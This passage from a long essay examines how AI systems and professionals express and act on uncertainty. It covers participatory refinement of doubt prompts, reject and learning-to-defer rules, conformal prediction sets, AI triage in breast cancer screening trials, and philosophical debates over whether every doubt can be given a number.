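The most ambitious proposal is participatory refinement, in which members of a profession work together to revise how a system expresses doubt. In the school example, the English teachers meet at the end of term to compare results. One of them found that the system had labelled as contested a student's claim that Shylock asks to be baptised. The claim is wrong, because another character demands the conversion. The teachers agree that only claims about what the play means, not about what happens in it, should count as contested. Another teacher reports that students have begun to write "readers disagree"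 in place of an argument, so the group adds a question that asks students to defend one reading. The system changes for the whole department, and the teachers review it again the next term.

Participatory refinement aims to improve the categories of doubt, and it has no final version. It is a group process, unlike personal settings, which each user adjusts alone. It also differs from active learning, in which a system requests human input on its least certain cases to become more accurate. Delacroix and colleagues want software that collects a group's revisions, tracks how different wordings perform and helps the group compare them. They suggest that teams of physicians, ethicists and patient advocates could decide when a medical system should raise a suspicion of abuse and how to word it.

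The example in Delacroix's interview is less persuasive. A GP flags an AI answer that left out key diagnostic tools, then discusses with other GPs how a system should signal that its answers may be incomplete. A missing diagnostic tool is a gap in knowledge, which a good guideline could fill. The example does suggest that the same meetings could catch ordinary mistakes.

Razeghi (2026), a computer scientist, has since worked out a version for texts in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*. Razeghi worries that people take a fluent answer for the settled meaning of a document, and proposes that systems show rival readings side by side, each with its assumptions and the passages that support it. A judge could then see one reading in which "carries" includes transport in a car and another in which the gun has to be on the person. Existing models can produce this with suitable prompts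 and access to the sources. Razeghi also lists criteria for judging the results, such as whether they preserve real ambiguity and whether a reader can trace each claim to its source, but reports no experiment.

Razeghi reserves understanding for people, who belong to a tradition and can answer for what they conclude. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, agree that a text can have several valid readings, but they argue that generative AI already "does" interpretation, though not as people do, and that it could do it better. Current models can write a competent case for either side of the glove compartment question, so the reason for leaving the decision to a judge can't be that AI is unable to interpret. It has to be that the judge is entitled to choose and a machine is not, or that the legal profession would lose something if judges stopped choosing.

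### Planners who toned down a forecast

The nearest thing to a field test is Leonardi and Leavell's *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (2026), which compared two American city planning organisations, called Ocean and Mountain, that used the same AI simulation tool. The study examined "artificial certainty", the illusion that people can know a complex and uncertain future. It drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026).

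The tool, UrbanSim, simulates how a policy would affect homes, jobs, traffic and land prices over 20 years, down to individual plots of land. Planners at Ocean told the public how detailed the data were, showed 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences became so absorbed in the simulation that they began to treat it as the real future and saw little need for planners to explain it.

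Planners at Mountain limited UrbanSim's role. They used it alongside other methods, showed ordinary charts with less detail, and kept the discussion of what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling. Their audiences still saw the forecasts as abstract aids and relied on the planners' judgment. Leonardi and Leavell call Ocean's approach "enhancement" and Mountain's "modulation", and they conclude that modulation preserved the experts' authority and a useful amount of doubt.

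This supports the idea that the form of an AI output affects how much doubt people perceive. But two organisations can differ in many ways besides their charts. The study examined authority and perceived certainty, so we don't know whether Mountain's plans turned out better. It also doesn't show that the use of numbers made Ocean's audiences perceive less doubt. Analysts can attach probability ranges to UrbanSim forecasts, and these might have made Ocean's audiences more cautious too.

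Mountain's success also had drawbacks. Its planners kept their position partly by limiting how much lay people took part in the modelling. They also decided how much uncertainty the public would see, while their own standing depended on the public feeling that it needed them. One Mountain modeller gave a more ordinary reason for leaving out detail, saying that busy officials would otherwise skim the report and throw it away.

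Leonardi and Leavell also discuss nurses who help arrange the transfer of critically ill children to specialist hospitals. The nurses gather measurements, observations and background, and condense them into a short numerical summary of the child's condition. They are careful about how much certainty the summary conveys, because too much could lead doctors to accept a transfer too early and too little could delay lifesaving care. Here the nurses' interpretation itself produces numbers, so interpretation and quantification are less opposed than the title *Beyond Quantification* suggests.

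### Objections and replies

The journal that published the 2025 paper has invited responses, but no formal reply seems to have appeared yet. The journal's editor-in-chief, Neil Lawrence, co-wrote the paper. In an interview with Flynn (2026), *Inside "RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"*, he described it as an invitation to discussion and not a definitive answer. That description is fair, since it is a position paper and reports no trial of its proposals. The paper does call for research on how different ways of expressing doubt affect the quality of professional judgment.

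Researchers could test whether prompts widen GPs' attention by showing GPs the same written cases with a percentage, an open prompt or neither, and recording what they asked the patient and what they noticed. Scoring whether a GP was right to record a suspicion would be harder because there is no reference answer, but this test doesn't need one. Existing experiments with AI tools that ask questions also bear on whether prompts widen attention.

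A more practical difficulty is that participatory refinement requires repeated meetings, while hospitals and schools usually buy AI to save time. The authors acknowledge this but reply that in medicine, teaching and the courts, continual discussion of what the work is for is part of doing it well, so the time is worthwhile. Lawrence adds that such processes are slower at first but can prevent serious mistakes. Neither reply includes an estimate of the hours needed or the mistakes avoided. Emily turned to ChatGPT because her colleagues had no time to talk, which suggests that they would have little time to redesign its replies.

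Delacroix also thinks professions must act soon. When an editorial in the *BMJ* said that the success of AI in consultations depends on robust governance, Delacroix and two colleagues objected that commercial pressure will probably settle the designs before regulation arrives. They may be right, but this urgency makes a slow method harder to recommend. A medical college could perhaps agree on a first version for one sensitive subject, such as abuse, and leave the rest until later.

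Professions can also hold on to bad norms. Schön wrote when the public had lost faith in professionals, partly because they seemed not to live up to their own standards. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, builds on Delacroix's work and fears that AI will make courts worse at seeing defendants as individuals, but also accepts that modern law has arguably excluded marginalised groups by design. Delacroix and colleagues would answer that participatory refinement is the best way to stop norms from becoming fixed, because it keeps them open to question. It works less well if the people questioning the norms all overlook the same problems.

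Sometimes a tool from outside helps people correct their views. Van Grunsven's example is communication technology for non-speaking autistic people, which has led others to see them as people with rich inner lives. An AI system might similarly help a profession by showing, for example, that its members record abuse less often for some groups of patients than for others. Finding such a pattern requires counting cases, so those who want professions to correct themselves also have a reason to want statistics.

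The people affected are not always included. While Delacroix and colleagues include patient advocates in their medical example, their education example includes teachers and subject experts but no students or parents. A patient advocate speaks for patients in general and may not foresee what one frightened patient would want. Delacroix's later work with doctors describes "triadic care", in which patients themselves shape the consultation along with clinicians and AI. The partner whom the doctor suspects also has an interest in what goes into the record, because a false accusation could do him serious harm.

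Finally, an open prompt still needs a threshold, because the system has to show it for some patients and not for others. Suppose the prompt appears whenever the system estimates the chance of abuse at more than 10%. A doctor whose patient is at 12% and a doctor whose patient is at 85% would then read the same gentle sentence about family dynamics, and neither could tell how worried to be. If most prompts turned out to concern families with nothing wrong, doctors would learn to ignore them. Delacroix and colleagues propose that the profession revise both the wording of a prompt and the conditions that trigger it, but doing this well would require knowing how often the prompts had been right. A practice could also show its doctors both the prompt and the percentage, which is compatible with the paper's proposal that systems express both kinds of doubt.

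## The case for computing uncertainty and referring the doubtful cases

Few AI systems are equally reliable on every case. If a system is right 99 times in 100 on half of a clinic's cases and only 70 times in 100 on the rest, the clinic can use the system's answers for the first half and send the other cases to a doctor. People who favour this arrangement think the system's own uncertainty is a good guide to which cases need a professional.

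### Chow's reject rule

The idea is at least as old as the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines that recognise written characters. In that work, it can be better to set a smudged letter aside for a clerk than to guess. By 1970, Chow had worked out when a machine should withhold an answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces research on abstention back to Chow.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 20 units and a review by a person costs 3. If the system's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it costs $20(1-p)$ on average. The system should act when this is no more than the cost of a review:

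$$20(1-p) \le 3, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{3}{20} = 0.85$$

A system that is 90% sure should therefore act, and one that is 80% sure should ask for a review. If the loss from an error were 60 units, the confidence needed to act would rise to 95%. As with Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, someone has to assign values to the losses before the formula can be used.

A selective prediction system answers only when it is confident enough. Researchers judge it by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and by its accuracy on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and is meant to raise accuracy. Doku proves that accuracy will fall at some point as the threshold rises if the system has an "inversion zone", a range of confidence in which it is right more often than on the cases above that range. For example, if a system is right on 90% of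 cases with confidence between 0.85 and 0.95 but on only 80% of cases above that, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would make it refer the cases it handles better to professionals. A hospital can look for such zones in past cases before it lets a system act on new ones.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule counts what a review costs but not the mistakes the reviewer makes. Learning to defer, a method that computer scientists have developed since 2018, counts both. Suppose the professional gets 25% of cases like this one wrong. Referral then costs 3 for the review and 5 for the expected errors, and the system should act when

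$$20(1-p) \le 3 + 0.25 \times 20, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 0.60$$

Under Chow's rule, a system that is 70% sure would refer the case to a person. Here it should act, because the expected loss is 6 if it acts and 8 if it refers the case. Cases that are hard for the system may be at least as hard for the person.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard way to train a system to defer to experts. The system has one output for each possible answer and one more for deferral. Each training case includes the correct answer and an expert's answer. Training strengthens the output for the correct answer, and also the deferral output whenever the expert was right. On a new case, the system defers if the deferral output is the strongest. The clinic therefore needs a record of its experts' past decisions, including decisions on the kinds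 of cases the system would now handle.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to several experts and to the information each of them gets. The system chooses the option with the lowest total of fees and the expected cost of errors. In the example above, a specialist who charges 6 units and errs on 5% of cases would cost 7 in total, less than the first professional's 8. But if a test costing 1 unit cut the first professional's error rate to 10%, that professional plus the test would cost 6 and be the best option. Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on benchmark datasets, not in a workplace.

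Referring a whole case to a doctor can waste information the machine has. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) imagine two yes-or-no facts that together determine which of four answers is correct. The machine has only one fact, drawn from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the other, from the patient's own account. Either fact alone leaves two possible answers, so the machine and the doctor are each right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better. If the doctor passes on what the patient said and the machine combines the facts, the answer is always right. Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose that systems request the missing fact and still decide the case, with a limit on how often they may interrupt the doctor. The doctor could also combine the facts if the system sent its finding along with the case.

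### Prediction sets

A system can refer a case along with a shortlist of possible answers. Split conformal prediction is a popular way to make the shortlist. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin problems that patients send in.

The clinic first needs calibration cases, which are past photographs that the model did not train on and that have a known diagnosis. Each one gets a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis a 90% chance, the score is 0.10, and if it gave only 15%, the score is 0.85. The clinic sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its cutoff the score with rank

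$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $\alpha$ is the share of misses the clinic will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, $k = 0.90 \times 100 = 90$, so the 90th smallest score is the cutoff.

If that score is 0.80, the list for a new photograph includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least a 20% chance. When the model gives melanoma 45%, psoriasis 30%, eczema 15% and all other diagnoses combined 10%, the doctor receives a list containing melanoma and psoriasis.

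The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new patient is like the 99 earlier ones, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists of diagnoses.

The 90% is an average over patients, though, and Hullman and colleagues note that medical authors have sometimes mistaken it for a figure that applies to each individual patient. The difference matters if a clinic lets the system act alone whenever the list has one entry. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and 400 get a longer list. At 90% coverage, about 100 of the 1,000 lists will miss the true diagnosis. If only 4 of those misses are among the longer lists, the other 96 are among the single diagnoses, so the system is wrong in 16% of the cases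 it settles alone. A clinic can require 90% coverage for each group of patients separately, but it then needs calibration cases from every group. If a group has fewer than nine, the method has to list every possible diagnosis for its patients.

A bare list also leaves out how likely each entry is. A doctor who sees "melanoma, psoriasis" can't apply a treatment threshold without knowing whether the chance of melanoma is 45% or 21%. Hullman and colleagues report a proof that such lists are ideal for someone who wants to guard against the worst outcome, but many decisions call for weighing the possible outcomes differently.

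The method also requires a reference answer for every calibration case. If a hospital calibrated a system on the Michigan patients with breathing failure, the lists would contain the physicians' averaged verdict at the chosen rate, including for patients on whom the physicians had disagreed. A system handling the family doctor's note about suspected abuse would have no agreed answers to calibrate on.

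In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) describe a system that revises an expert's list of possible answers. A doctor, for example, proposes some diagnoses, and the system deletes the unlikely ones and adds likely ones that the doctor left out. It applies one cutoff to the doctor's suggestions and another to its own additions. The clinic limits how often the system may delete a correct diagnosis and how often it may fail to add the correct one when the doctor has missed it. In tests that included written medical cases, the joint lists could be shorter than lists from the person or the AI alone, contain the right answer more often, or both.

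Doctors who work with such a system may start to propose different lists, for instance shorter ones for patients they think it handles well. New cases then no longer resemble the calibration cases, and the guarantee no longer holds. Noorani and colleagues offer a second version that adjusts its cutoffs after every case, but it needs the true answer to each one.

### Separate roles

The practical case for dividing the work came from two American medical researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, they think that AI which assists with every image has fallen short of expectations. Rajpurkar's explanation is that "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", so they ignore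 some good suggestions and follow some bad ones. The two authors don't consider complete automation the best choice either, and they propose three workflows:

- AI first: the system does the opening part of the job, such as summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the images, and the system then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
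- Case allocation: AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and how clear each case is.

A hospital could switch between having AI look first and having the doctor look first. In one example, a trauma centre has AI look at chest X-rays first overnight, but has the doctor go first during resident teaching.

Only case allocation uses doubt to choose who decides. It also avoids part of the problem Emanuel raised about doctors overruling a very accurate system, because nobody overrules the system on the cases it clears. In their editorial, Rajpurkar and Topol propose a plan but report no results of their own. They ask hospitals to run pilots and publish the results, and they suggest that independent bodies certify the systems, since the US drug regulator's safety reviews don't cover how a tool fits into a hospital's work.

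### Breast cancer screening

Researchers have tested case allocation most thoroughly in breast cancer screening. Most women who attend have no cancer, and a biopsy can show whether a suspicious finding is cancer. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for more tests.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this approach on past German examinations. Their system cleared examinations it was confident were normal, flagged those it was confident were suspicious, and left the rest to a radiologist. At two sites that had supplied no training data, the system working alone found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women. The average radiologist did better,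 with 87.2% and 93.4%. When the system decided only the cases it was confident about and a radiologist decided the rest, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.3%, and the system cleared 63% of the examinations. The combination did better than radiologists alone because the system, though less accurate than they were overall, was more accurate on the cases it was confident about.

The study was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every confident verdict. Radiologists had found every cancer in the data at screening, so a cancer that both they and the system missed could not count against the system. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the system, funded the study.

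In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could use Vara's system. The system tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the system classified it as suspicious with high confidence, an alarm prompted the radiologist to look again. These alarms led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists saw no prediction for the remaining examinations.

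Radiologists still read the tagged examinations, but faster, taking a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations without a tag or an alarm. The researchers could therefore only model what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. In the model, radiologists had 56.7% less to read and recalled 15% fewer women than without AI, while keeping nearly all of the gain in detection.

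The radiologists also chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the data, and several checks supported the correction, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

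*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which used a different system with 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Every woman had the usual two readers. When the AI recommended a recall and the readers did not, radiologists looked again. They reviewed 1,345 examinations this way, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine reading. The researchers then simulated saving labour by having the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy.

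Two other trials help show how much of the reading a screening programme can leave to AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading by one or two radiologists, depending on the AI's risk score. In Spain, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested a strategy that counted low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading. The same 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could see what the AI strategy missed.

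Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final MASAI results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the figure for the reduction in reading workload comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

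| Study | What happened to examinations the AI rated clear | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Recalls with AI | Reading work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | Radiologists read them as usual, with a "normal" tag | 5.7 and 6.7 | 2.5% lower, within chance | Total not measured |
| de Vries and colleagues | AI replaced the second reader (simulated) | 9.7 and 10.7 | 0.8% lower | Up to 31% lower |
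| Gommers and colleagues | One radiologist read them | 5.0 and 6.4 | No significant rise | 44% lower |
| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | Nobody read them | 6.3 and 7.3 | 14.8% higher | 63.6% lower |

Detection rose in all four studies, but most of the gain comes from alarms and other help with suspicious images, not from clearing the normal ones. The Scottish study separates the two effects. The extra reviews alone found the 11 cancers but raised recalls by 11.3% and reading by 6%. Replacing the second reader on clear cases found no extra cancers, but in one simulated version it cut reading by 37% and recalls by 12.2% while missing none of the cancers that routine screening had found. The higher recall rate in Spain must come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support, since nobody recalled the women whose examinations were cleared.

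Radiologists who used the German system found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal, about 1 in 7,700. Automatic clearing would have missed them. In Spain, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 24 that standard reading found, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The AI had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist using the AI strategy looked at them. A programme that adopted the strategy would find more cancers in total but miss some that it now catches.

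Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists miss appear only later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to detect a substantial increase and found none. This is the best evidence that sorting by risk is safe, though the system tested removed only one of the two readers.

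Finding more cancers isn't always better for patients. In the German study, 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, so some women may have been treated unnecessarily. Choosing a threshold also involves values. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using the same AI, and the one that saved the most reading, 44%, missed one cancer that routine screening had caught. The programme and the women it serves should decide how much of radiologists' time is worth one missed cancer, since that can't be determined from a confidence score.

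### Unfamiliar cases

All of these methods work badly if a system is confident when it is wrong. Doku's review of earlier research describes neural networks that were often overconfident and uncertainty measures that worked on familiar data but failed once the data changed.

Doku distinguishes a lack of data from a change in circumstances. One test used film ratings and treated predictions based on many past ratings as more reliable. For new users and little-known films, withholding the predictions based on few ratings made the rest more accurate. But on ratings from a later period, the method was no more dependable than withholding predictions at random, because old ratings can be plentiful but out of date. Checking whether several models disagreed, or how recent the data were, helped but did not fully solve the problem. A hospital with thousands of pneumonia records from before a new virus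 would have a similar problem.

A milder version of this problem may have occurred in Scotland. The AI's maker advised the researchers to recalibrate it before the study, but they lacked the time and permissions, so they used thresholds from older data. The system then flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a software change in the X-ray machines may have caused the increase, though it could also have been natural variation.

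Performance also differs between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, put the average accuracy of AI working alone at 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the plausible range for a new programme was 0.73 to 0.96. The review recommends that each programme test a system on its own patients before using it. It also concludes that the evidence doesn't support replacing radiologists, though it came too early to include the final Swedish results.

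Newer models don't necessarily fix confident mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%. The improvement was in cancers that radiologists were already catching, though no system could flag every interval cancer because some are invisible at screening.

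Some unfamiliar cases are easy to recognise without a confidence measure. The Scottish system did not read about 10% of examinations because they fell outside its intended use, and those women had the normal two readers.

### Experts who change

Learning to defer requires an estimate of how often the professional is wrong, and that error rate can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. In the example with costs of 20 and 3, if the professional's error rate rose from 25% to 35%, the system's threshold for acting should fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

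Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert was right on recent cases and defers less when the expert does worse. In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, the combined accuracy score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday images, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could have been chance.

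Such a system learns how well an expert is performing only from the cases it refers. If it refers very few, it may not detect that a tired radiologist has recovered after lunch. In cancer screening, the final diagnosis can take months to be recorded, which is too long to track changes within a day. That may matter less than it seems, since Mou and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. They also warn that employers could use records of experts' performance to monitor staff.

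Referral may change how well experts read, because a radiologist who no longer sees the clear cases reads fewer images, and a higher share of them are difficult. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed no such effect in their simulations. Experiments with clinicians address more directly how doctors respond to a referred case or a shortlist.

### Doubts that don't lower confidence

A system can be confident, well calibrated and correct, and still keep a case that a professional should have seen. Suppose the family doctor's patient comes in with another headache. A system that diagnoses headaches gives tension headache a 96% chance, and it is right. Under Chow's rule it should act, since 96% is above the 85% threshold. But the doctor's doubt was about the pattern of visits and what might be happening at home. The system's confidence doesn't measure that doubt, so it gives no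 reason to refer the patient.

A system can also be confident because its reference answers hid a disagreement, as the Michigan labels did. If three of five teachers call an essay's reading of Shylock's conversion defensible, two disagree, and researchers record only the majority view, the label is "defensible". If the panel always splits the same way on similar essays, they all get that label, and a system trained on them could become 99% confident in an answer that 40% of the teachers reject.

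Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping each teacher's verdict. A well-calibrated system would then give "defensible" about a 60% chance, and a threshold of 85% would send the essay to a teacher. This refers the right essays but treats the teachers' disagreement as random. The teacher who receives the essay still needs to know that colleagues read the play differently, and why.

An organisation can also refer cases by subject, however confident the system is. A court might require a judge to decide every disputed reading of a statute, and a clinic might send every suspicion of abuse to a doctor. Such rules are easy to check and don't depend on calibration. But they work only when someone can tell the subject of a case from the start, which is hard when a patient who has been abused reports only a headache.

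## Whether every professional doubt can be given a number

A system that diagnoses headaches has no probability for what might be happening in a patient's home, but its designers could add one. Some founders of modern probability theory thought that the doctor already has such a probability, even if unstated, because the doctor's choices reveal it. If they were right, every professional doubt can be given a number.

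### What bets reveal

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage treated probability as the strength of one person's belief, inferred from that person's choices. Suppose a doctor would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a patient has pneumonia. The doctor's probability of pneumonia is then 30%. The method also works for events that happen only once. A lawyer can price a ticket that pays $1 if an appeal court rules that a gun in a glove compartment is "carried", even if no court has considered the point. Under this approach, Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable doubt no longer holds, because people can price bets on both kinds.

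The prices must be consistent with one another to avoid a certain loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its opposite also to degree 0.51. That person would pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each, or $1.02 for both. Exactly one ticket will win, so they lose 2 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and people whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability are safe from it. Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and according to the encyclopedia, what he meant it to show still causes confusion. Savage reached a similar result from choices in general. He showed that people whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency choose as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome.

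The betting argument concerns consistency and offers little guidance on accuracy. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 90% can both avoid a Dutch book. A bet also needs someone who can settle it, and nobody could settle one on whether the family doctor was right to record a suspicion of abuse. The doctor could bet on what a panel of colleagues would say, but the odds would then measure the doctor's confidence in that prediction rather than in the decision to record the suspicion.

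### Doubts without a single number

One of Savage's conditions is that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that people can also be undecided, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. If a doctor were indifferent between recording a suspicion of abuse and leaving it out, a trivial advantage, such as a minute less typing, would decide the matter, but it wouldn't if the doctor were undecided. The doctor has to do one or the other by the end of the appointment, and an observer could call that choice a preference, but it doesn't show that the doctor had one beforehand. Similarly, working backwards from a decision to a treatment threshold gives the number that would justify the decision, but the doctor may not have held that number.

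John Maynard Keynes denied in 1921 that people can give every probability a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* records. He also distinguished how far evidence favours a conclusion from how much evidence there is. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and another has never been tossed. A person might give each a 50% chance of landing heads next time, despite having far more evidence about the first coin.

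Defenders of single numbers reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes the probability. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, a head on the next toss moves the much-tossed coin from 50% to 50.5% and the new coin from 50% to 67%. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) agrees that Keynes's argument is not conclusive for this reason. It adds that Daniel Ellsberg's later challenge is harder to answer because it concerns what people choose.

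Ellsberg's best-known example, from 1961, uses an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can choose between bets that pay the same prize:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they are maximising their chance of winning, the preference for A means they think red is more likely than blue. The preference for D means they think "blue or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", so they must also think blue is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a person who compares the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning would make both.

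Researchers disagree about whether such people are being reasonable. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that these people are following a habit that makes sense when the person offering a bet might have rigged it. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than one would expect from its fame.

Theories of imprecise probability allow a range or set of probabilities in place of a single figure. Ranges can arise even when each separate estimate is exact. Suppose a system gives a breathless patient a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 60% chance of heart failure, but has no information on how often the two occur together. The chance that the patient has both could be anything from 30% to 60%, and any single figure would go beyond the evidence.

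Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities does not always avoid the problem. Suppose a doctor knows only that a drug takes between one and four hours to pass through the stomach. The chance that it takes less than two hours is one in three if every time in that range is equally likely, but two in three if every speed is equally likely. The doctor has the same information in both cases and has only described it differently.

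Ranges are useful when there is a threshold to compare them with. If antibiotics are worth giving when the probability of infection is above 10%, a range of 20% to 60% is enough to justify them. A range of 5% to 30% doesn't settle the question, and a system could therefore refer the case to a doctor. The doctor still has to treat or wait, so somebody needs a rule for choosing within the range, such as taking the option with the best worst case, as Ellsberg's subjects seemed to do. The width of a range is also a poor guide to how much evidence there is, because two good tests that contradict each other can produce a wide range.

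### Numbers for values

A doctor can be sure of the facts and still be unsure whether safety or the patient's control over her own record should come first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should treat such doubts much as they treat doubts about facts. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option according to one moral view. To compare options, a person averages each option's choiceworthiness across the views, giving more weight to the more credible ones:

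$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i) \times CW_i(A)$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is the person's confidence in view $i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is how choiceworthy option $A$ is on that view.

MacAskill and colleagues argue for the parallel partly through the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong if chickens were persons, but isn't sure whether they are. She also can't tell whether her doubt comes from knowing too little about chickens' experiences or from not knowing what makes something a person. They think it would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat the chicken.

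Suppose the family doctor has 0.6 confidence in a safety view, on which recording the suspicion scores +10, and 0.4 in a patient-control view, on which it scores −20. Not recording scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of recording is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

so the doctor should leave the suspicion out. A simpler rule, to do whatever is most likely to be right, would favour recording it. MacAskill and colleagues reject that rule because it ignores how much is at stake on each view.

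But the −20 depends on the units of the patient-control view. Halving all the scores on that view doesn't change how it compares the options, but the score for recording becomes $6 - 4 = +2$, so the doctor should write the note. The answer therefore depends on how the two scales compare, and neither view has to include that information.

MacAskill and colleagues think people can often compare the scales. If two views differ on a single issue, such as whether animals count, it's natural to assume they agree about everything else. Two doctors might likewise agree on how bad violence is and differ only over how much the patient's consent matters.

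One shared judgment isn't always enough to set an exchange rate between two moral theories. Suppose a drug would give nine more years to each of two people who would otherwise die at the same age. Utilitarians, who add up wellbeing, and prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who have had less of it, agree that treating both people is twice as good as treating one. If prioritarians measure a life by the square root of its length, extending it from 16 to 25 years is worth 1 of their units, while extending it from 64 to 73 is worth only about 0.54. Each extension is worth 9 utilitarian units, so the two cases imply different exchange rates.

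The book's main answer is that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. On this account, a patient-control view with a score of −20 and one with a score of −10 are different moral views, and the doctor has to decide how credible each is by considering cases and arguments. This explains what a comparison of scales would mean, but the doctor still has to decide how much the patient's control matters.

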